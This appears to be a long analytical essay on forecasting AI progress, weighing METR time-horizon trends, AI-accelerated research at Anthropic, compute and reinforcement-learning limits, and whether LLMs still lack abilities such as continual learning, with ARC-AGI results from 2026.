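The argument is circular as evidence that AGI is coming, because it assumes that AGI arrives, so it gives anyone who doubts this no reason to expect the curve to steepen. It also shouldn't make AGI seem closer to people who accept the assumption. Someone who already expects AGI in 2035 learns only that the curve must turn sharply upward by then. If they used to think a one-year horizon was enough for AGI and now require an infinite one, they should expect AGI later than they did before, because they have raised the standard.

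AGI may not need an infinite horizon on METR's scale. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes the people who succeed at it. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. An AI that could do half of all such seven-year tasks would have a finite horizon but surpass nearly everyone. METR's tasks also involve no collaboration or feedback from a manager, so it isn't clear what a horizon of several years would mean.

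A better version of the argument doesn't assume that AGI arrives. Suppose AI does better than people on short tasks, but people gain more from extra time. Let $a$ be AI's lead on a one-hour task, in units of what a person gains from doubling the time available, and let $b$ be what AI gains from the same doubling. People catch up at a task length of $t$ hours, where

$$\log_2 t = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

If $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, people catch up after four doublings, at 16 hours. Raising $a$, AI's lead, to 3 and then to 4 moves this point to 64 hours and then to 256, which is exponential growth. If $a$ stays at 2, raising $b$, which measures how well AI uses extra time, to 0.75 also moves the point to 256 hours, but raising it to 1 means that people never catch up. Steady progress in $b$ would therefore make the catch-up time grow faster than exponentially.

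Researchers could test whether AI is closing that gap. However, the formula describes the task length at which people overtake AI, whereas METR measures the task length at which AI's success rate falls to half. METR's measure could keep growing smoothly even after AI had surpassed people on tasks of every length.

METR found that one such curve, a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, fitted the early data worse than an exponential. But that comparison ended in March 2025, before most of the fast period, so it can't rule out later steepening.

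### AI that speeds up AI research

AI now does some of the work of improving AI, which gives a more direct reason to expect acceleration. Better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner. But research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. If each doubling makes research $f$ times as fast, and the next doubling needs $d$ times as much research, each doubling takes $d/f$ times as long as the last.

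If research is 25% faster and the next doubling is 12.5% harder, the ratio is 1.125/1.25, or 0.9, as in the 36-month example. If the percentages are swapped, the ratio is 1.11 and progress slows, even though AI is helping more and more. So showing that AI speeds up research is not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on the size of the effect. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

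The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

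The comparison period began in March 2024, so it already includes much of the earlier speed-up. A second doubling of pace would be much better evidence of superexponential growth than the change in 2024 alone. If time horizons had sped up to match, their doubling time should have fallen to around two months, but the November figure was 3.6 months. This doesn't contradict METR's assessment, because the assessment covers one company and includes unreleased models, while the chart covers public models from many companies. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. But the acceleration at Anthropic hasn't yet produced an obvious upward curve on METR's chart.

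METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80% figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is therefore stronger than the public evidence that AI is the cause.

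METR and Anthropic have also interpreted similar evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers' work. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times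 as much labour.

Cotra allows for some uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and gets a range of four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, the final estimate is that labour speeds up about ten times, close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. By the same calculation, a tenfold speed-up of labour only doubles the pace of progress. AI's help would have to keep growing just to maintain that pace, and grow faster still for progress to keep accelerating.

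### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

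They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Most definitions of AGI require less than this.

The forecasts draw on several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
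| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent, since they rely heavily on recent data from one company. Some of that data consists of staff members' own estimates, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

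The February 2027 date needs particular caution. Less than three months earlier, even with the most aggressive version of its model, the group had estimated less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. The group then kept only the few runs in which that speed-up happened, and many of those runs were already heading for very rapid progress. When the group also required only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

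Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion about why the model had been wrong. The model may have underestimated how much AI helps with research, in which case the earlier dates make sense. But METR's estimate could also be too high. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the speed-up from AI is about 1.24, and the group has kept the wrong runs.

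## The view that the curve will bend

People who expect METR's curve to bend give two reasons. Some think the results already show a slowdown. Others see no slowdown in them yet, but expect one once companies can no longer increase their spending on chips and electricity so quickly. The evidence for these two claims is mostly separate, because METR's line could look straight until spending growth slows.

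### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic:

$$H(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

Here $H$ is the time horizon at date $t$, $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the early growth rate, and $m$ is the midpoint, the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is far larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters:

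$$H(t) \approx L e^{-km} \cdot e^{kt}$$

This is an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of $\ln 2 / k$. The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the combination $Le^{-km}$, so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later would leave the early part of the curve unchanged. Early data can therefore determine that combination precisely without constraining the ceiling.

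A logistic curve falls below its early exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. If the ceiling is 1,320 hours, about eight working months, the current horizon of about 40 hours is 3% of the ceiling and therefore only 3% shorter than it would be with no ceiling. If the ceiling is 200 hours, the shortfall is still only 20%. Both shortfalls are smaller than the error in METR's estimate for a single model, which can easily be a factor of two.

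The doubling time also lengthens as the curve nears its ceiling. If it started at 3.6 months, it would be 4.5 months when the horizon reached 20% of the ceiling and 7.2 months at the midpoint. A change that large should be obvious after a few models, but by then the horizon can double only once more.

Ordinary benchmark scores do bend, because they can't pass 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises charts that fit exponentials to such scores. One fitted curve, for a test that compares AI's work with that of human experts, would have passed 100% within about six weeks. The criticism is correct, but a flattening score doesn't necessarily mean that ability is flattening. If a model's odds of a right answer triple every year, its score goes from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. METR's chart is therefore a better place to look for a bend.

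### The sigmoid fit of February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 models that had been the best of their time. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The best-fitting curve had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, and the researchers concluded that progress had already passed that point.

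A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its midpoint. Kwa and colleagues give OpenAI's o3, released that April, a horizon of nearly two hours, and GPT-5's horizon in August was two hours and 17 minutes. If the curve's midpoint fell between them, in June, its ceiling would be roughly four hours.

The result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. They minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. If a curve predicts one minute for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, it is wrong by a factor of 30 but by less than a minute. If the same curve is 10% too low for GPT-5, it is wrong by almost 14 minutes, and that error counts about 200 times as much after squaring. Fitting in minutes therefore matches the curve mostly to the last few models, all released in 2025, and gives very little weight to the previous six years.

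Giving recent models more weight is reasonable if the trend has changed. But METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon, so the longest horizons are the least certain in minutes, and Ge and colleagues' method gives them the most weight. By their measure, the logistic curve's typical error was about five minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR chose its line to minimise a different kind of error.

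Later models soon passed the ceiling:

| Model | When METR published its result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Early February 2026 | About 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Late February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

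The figures for GPT-5.2 and Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Ge and colleagues didn't include the Opus 4.5 result, which METR had published almost seven weeks before they posted their paper. That result wouldn't have settled the matter, because its 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*. METR had also just moved to its enlarged task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about six hours, still less than a sixth of the current horizon.

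In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander ranks this fit first among sigmoids that people declared too early. The ridicule is fair about the June 2025 date, but a failed estimate of a ceiling isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. The only clear change in slope so far is upward. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here* compared several curves using a score that penalises extra parameters, and a line that steepens in early 2024 scored better than a single straight line or a smooth curve.

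### Several S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues' more interesting argument doesn't depend on that fit. They split a model's horizon into two parts:

$$\text{horizon} = \gamma_1 \times \text{base ability} \times (1 + \gamma_2 \times \text{reasoning ability})$$

Base ability comes mainly from pre-training, and reasoning ability comes from later training to work through problems step by step. Each follows its own logistic curve, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. Because the two are multiplied, rapid improvement in reasoning can keep overall ability growing after base ability levels off. In their estimates, base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning ability would pass its midpoint in June 2026.

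Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about multiplying several logistic curves, one for each technology, with evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially at first, slows a little as each technology matures, and levels off after the last one. With five technologies, growth slows by about a fifth of its original rate as each one matures. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line assumes that researchers will keep finding new methods as important as reasoning. Ge and colleagues write that the data can't settle whether they will, and leave the question to people who know the field.

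This is a good account of what the forecast requires, but the dates in the fitted model also look wrong. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon, a seven-month doubling time gives about five hours by that date, but Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in May. The model could still be right if the midpoint for reasoning is later, but nobody knows how much later.

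Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They had too few models to test the curves on data they hadn't used for fitting, their model has more parameters than METR's, and nobody has verified that the two abilities multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say their aim is to show that forecasts of it are fragile. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a firmer title but the same aim, and also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

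### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Forecasters don't have to guess the trend's ceiling if they know what drives the trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress if better algorithms also depend on compute.

In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by the quality of the algorithms $A$. Algorithms improve at the rate

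$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the compute used for experiments, $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If $E$ stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. For the percentage to stay constant, $E^\lambda$ has to grow as fast as $A^\beta$, so in the long run algorithms grow at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate,

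$$\text{growth rate of horizon} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth rate of compute}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much the horizon responds to effective compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. If experimental compute also grows tenfold, algorithms eventually become about nine times as efficient, and the horizon becomes 7.7 times as long. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double. The curve bends but has no ceiling, so AI still eventually reaches any given horizon length.

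As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members have nearly the same algorithms but used different amounts of compute. Across about a ten-thousandfold range of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as their theoretical model requires. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. They don't consider this evidence decisive.

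One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

The second delay is longer because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, but one due at the start of 2035 would slip by seven. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it takes longer to reach a length of one month, and more of its growth happens after the slowdown.

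The delays would be even longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

Other assumptions make the delays too long. The most important is that only compute limits algorithmic progress, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. When Whitfill and colleagues added human labour, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45%, close to the result without it. But they assumed that research staff grow 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour could grow much faster. With their values, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to compensate. Cotra's estimate that AI has already made labour at Anthropic about ten times as productive suggests that such growth is possible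 for a while, but it would have to be repeated every year.

The model also doesn't easily explain recent progress. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute should have grown almost twice as fast when the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. Either something else can drive the trend for years at a time, or companies found a better use for the compute they already had.

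### The cost of more reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for that better use. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that it has already delivered most of the gains that take little compute. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares two ways of using more compute, training a model with more reinforcement learning and letting it think for longer when it answers.

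OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show how its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with the compute used to answer and with the compute used for reinforcement learning. Using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart that includes o3 fits this well, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase.

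Ord then compares this with pre-training, which grew about a hundredfold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Earlier studies suggest that about 1,000 times as much thinking gives the same benefit as one such generation. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, so it would need to grow about a millionfold to match that benefit.

Ord estimates that the compute used for reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold, but from such a small base that this at most doubled the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would make training about a million times as expensive. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from tenfold or hundredfold increases,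 after which progress by this route would no longer be cheap.

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) uses these figures to argue that physical limits alone make AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely, and adds that the millionfold increase would bring only a modest improvement. This misreads the calculation, because Ord estimates that the gain would equal a full GPT generation, and the millionfold increase is needed only if that gain comes entirely from more reinforcement learning with 2025 methods. Companies can also improve the methods, and better training tasks could give larger gains from the same compute.

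If Ord is right, longer thinking is the main remaining way to turn more compute into better performance. A company pays for training once but pays for thinking every time someone uses the model, and few customers would pay 100 times as much for each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. If it fell tenfold a year, an answer that costs 100 times too much today would be affordable in two years. Epoch AI also points out that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. Ord's figures come almost entirely from one company's charts, and OpenAI left the absolute amounts of compute off the original o1 chart.

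The slowdown hasn't appeared in the year since Ord wrote. Horizons doubled about four times in the 15 months from GPT-5's release to November 2026. This doesn't refute Ord, who allowed for another jump or two. METR's tests also give models ample thinking time, so horizons could keep rising while the cost of each task rises too. One commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected reinforcement learning's whole boost to put the trend less than a year ahead of its old path. The trend is already almost a year and a half ahead, since models would have reached 40 hours in spring 2028 at the original pace.

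### Money, chips and power

If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year and chips do 50% more computation per dollar and per watt each year, spending and electricity use must each grow about 2.7-fold a year. The same commenter expected the first one-gigawatt data-centre campuses for a single AI company in 2026. At 2.7-fold annual growth, the equivalent campus would need about seven gigawatts in 2028 and 50 in 2030, roughly a tenth of average US electricity use. If each gigawatt costs $50 billion to build and equip, the 2030 campus would cost $2.5 trillion.

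One company seems unlikely to do that on schedule. Larger sites also take longer to build, and Whitfill and colleagues cite Epoch AI's projection that these lead times will slow the growth of compute. Borrowing lets companies build before they have the revenue, but it also makes the trend depend on lenders. If investors lost confidence, growth could slow well before any shortage of chips or power.

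Companies can delay the effect on AI progress by spreading a training run over several sites or taking compute away from serving customers. In the talk *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks* (2025), Becker said the compute that matters could be training compute, experimental compute or research spending as a whole. These needn't slow down at the same time.

Whether major milestones will arrive before a slowdown matters, as Becker expects in *Straight lines on graphs*, depends mostly on the current pace and on where someone sets the milestone. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and supposes that horizon growth halves at the start of 2028:

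| 50% time horizon | 3.6-month doubling, no slowdown | 3.6-month doubling, slowdown in 2028 | 7-month doubling, no slowdown | 7-month doubling, slowdown in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | July 2027 | July 2027 | February 2028 | March 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | July 2028 | February 2029 | March 2030 | May 2032 |
| 80,000 hours (a career) | March 2030 | May 2032 | April 2033 | July 2038 |

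At the current pace, models would reach a one-month horizon before the slowdown begins, and the slowdown would delay a one-year horizon by only seven months. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, also before the slowdown. If such a system could speed up research without much more compute, the later dates in the table would be too late.

The slowdown matters much more for anyone who thinks AGI requires a career-length horizon, or who attributes the fast pace since 2024 to a one-time shift of compute into reinforcement learning. If the horizon goes back to doubling every seven months, a slowdown in 2028 delays the one-year horizon by more than two years and the career-length horizon by more than five.

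## From chatbots to agents, and whether something is still missing

Even a career-length software horizon wouldn't amount to AGI if today's kind of AI lacked some ability that AGI needs. One argument that nothing essential is missing is based on the history of AI products instead of charts. The first chatbots knew nothing about recent events, and web search fixed that. They failed at problems with several steps, and reasoning models do much better. They could only talk, but agents can also act. Critics treated each failing as a basic limit of the technology, and developers got past each one within about three years, so on this argument they should get past the next one too.

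### How developers overcame three limits

ChatGPT had almost no information about events after 2021 when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It ran on a large language model (LLM), a network that learns by predicting text. An LLM's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed after training. In early 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI connected their chatbots to the web. A program runs a search and puts text from the results into the model's context, which is the text the model can use while it answers. The model can then report yesterday's news without any change to its weights. Search addressed the objection that chatbots are always out of date, but the model retains nothing from the search results once they leave its context.

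Another objection was that LLMs only repeat patterns from their training text and can't reason. The response was reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, which OpenAI used to train its first reasoning model, o1, released in September 2024. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer and other people can't, even with Google. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on these questions in 2023, while o1 got about 70% right, roughly the experts' level.

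Agents came from putting a model inside a scaffold, as METR does in its tests. Programmers built scaffolds around GPT-4 in spring 2023, most famously AutoGPT, but these agents often got stuck repeating themselves. Agents worked much better once developers used reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks with tools. By 2025, companies were selling agents that could write software or operate a computer. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task.

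Critics have also wrongly predicted that LLMs would never learn particular things. In 2022 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the example that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed no text explains this, so not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this within a year.

### What three successes can support

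Three out of three is a good record but a short one. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, gives a rough idea of how much it supports. Suppose every limit has the same unknown chance of falling, and that any value of this chance was equally likely beforehand. After $s$ successes in a row, the probability that the next $n$ limits all fall is

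$$\frac{s+1}{s+n+1}$$

Under the rule, after three successes, the next limit has a 4/5 (80%) chance of being overcome. If four limits stand between today's AI and AGI, the chance of overcoming all four is 4/8 (50%). The rule doesn't predict when this would happen.

Even these figures are too high, because people chose the three limits after developers had overcome them. The first ChatGPT also made up facts and couldn't learn permanently from its users. Developers have reduced the first problem and found ways around the second, but they have eliminated neither. If both count as failures, developers have overcome three limits out of five. The chance that they overcome the next one then drops to 57%, and the chance that they overcome all of the next four drops to 17%.

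The three successes also had little in common. Connecting a search engine was mostly ordinary software engineering. Reasoning required a training method that hadn't worked well before, and ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, puts reasoning systems on a par with the invention of LLMs. A company can't plan a breakthrough of that size the way it can plan to buy four times as many chips next year. The history of AI products is therefore evidence that researchers often find new methods, but it provides little evidence about what scaling up the current method would achieve.

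It also can't show how many limits remain, because people mostly notice a limit when a product runs into it. Few people complained in 2022 that chatbots couldn't manage a month-long project, because chatbots still failed at hour-long ones.

### The missing-ingredient objection

Some critics think AGI needs abilities that LLMs lack and won't gain through progress in other skills. They disagree about how to build AI that has them. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but won't be an LLM. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

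For Bouchard, general intelligence means learning fast, and AI learns extremely slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. It also couldn't adapt afterward. Some top players suspected that its win rate stopped rising because they met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. For many human skills, far less data is available than for StarCraft. Almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions are available, for example, and business deals are often made in private.

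Thane Ruthenis made a related argument in *A Bear Case*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but Ruthenis thought LLMs were often excellent at one task and bad at another much like it. On this view, an LLM can do tasks whose solutions are in its training data, and close variants of them, and people overestimate its general ability because they don't know what the data contains. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to help where answers are easy to check and to do little elsewhere.

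Between them, the critics name four main gaps. LLMs lack continual learning, because their weights stop changing when training ends. They lack data efficiency, meaning they need far more examples than people do. They are poor at hierarchical planning, or breaking a goal into smaller goals, and those into smaller ones, without losing track of the original. They also don't produce new ideas.

This objection can hold even if METR's trend continues unchanged. A forecaster can't predict when an ability will arrive from a curve that is still at zero. The best way to judge the objection is to look at the state of each gap in late 2026.

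### New ideas in mathematics

The claim about new ideas has fared worst. In November 2025 Bouchard asked why LLMs, after generating trillions of words, hadn't produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a million times more data and compute would change this. Less than nine months later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. The conjecture is that if no single broken link can split a network in two, some collection of closed loops in the network uses every link exactly twice.

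More famous problems followed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

The models couldn't have copied these proofs from their training data, because nobody had written them. Even if they only combined known techniques, human mathematicians do a lot of that too, and Bouchard had asked only for a correct and novel idea. Ruthenis didn't expect longer reasoning to solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, the post's other predictions might be invalid. Plenty of mathematics is still unsolved, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is close enough to solving mathematics that the rest of the forecast needs a new defence.

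Mathematics is a favourable field for AI, though, because a computer can check a formal proof and mathematicians had already stated the problems. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees 2026 as the year AI showed it could work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Choosing a good question, or inventing a concept that opens a new field, may be a different ability. ARC Prize is developing a test of this "invention gap", ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

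### Learning an unfamiliar game

GPT-5.6 Sol solved a decades-old conjecture while still failing at simple puzzle games. The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes, which penalises blind trial and error.

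When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. On 1 May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%.

ARC Prize compared Astra's results with those of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and that it needed about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

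This result answers part of Bouchard's argument about data. AlphaStar's 60,000 years of practice were all on a single game, whereas Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. Astra's training still used far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the argument holds for training. But an employer who gives an AI a new job cares mostly about how much experience it needs on that job. Astra was also efficient only in its number of moves. Its best run cost about $18,800, enough to pay people to attempt roughly 1,470 games at ARC Prize's rates.

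ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't think Astra meets this definition. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust its new ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

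The ability doesn't seem to come automatically with others. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which both use static puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This supports the critics' general point that progress on one skill needn't bring progress on another. Developers could practise on 25 games that ARC Prize had made public, so some of the leading models' gains may come from training on similar games.

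Still, the speed of the change weakens the case for inferring from a flat curve that a capability will take a long time to arrive. In May 2026, forecasters had only scores below 1% to extrapolate from, and four months later the best score was almost perfect. The critics were right that curves for other skills couldn't have predicted when this would happen, but they also had no grounds for thinking it was far off.

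### Memory and long plans

Astra's 99.9% depended on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the alternative, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses the history when it gets too long. The difference is large:

| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
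|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard set-up, at 81.2%. OpenAI had seen the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overall score tripled with these features. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol completed all six levels with its memory features on.

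Both sides can use this result. Critics can say that memory was the missing ingredient, and that ARC Prize is right to expect a real AGI to succeed in the standard set-up. Their opponents can say that engineers supplied it by changing two settings. This isn't continual learning in the strict sense, however, because the weights stay the same.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that is a clear example of the substitute. The system tests guesses about a game's rules by trying a few actions at a time. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which it can consult after the earlier text has dropped out of its context. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours, without training any weights on the test games.

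Files are evidently enough for a few hours of puzzles, but someone who has spent a year in a job has also learned much that nobody would think to write down, such as which colleague's estimates are always too optimistic. Developers can retrain models on records of past work, but only in batches, and the results depend on what the records contain. The ARC-AGI games are too short to test whether files and occasional retraining can replace what a person learns in a year, so continual learning remains the critics' best candidate for a missing ability.

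The evidence on planning is less favourable to them. Ruthenis wrote in early 2025 that software agents broke down once the code became complex, and doubted that they would improve much. By November 2026, Astra had a horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, which would be hard to reach without keeping track of subgoals. ARC Prize also watched Astra play games with a tool that let it run code it had written. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to navigate, fight, predict patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened.

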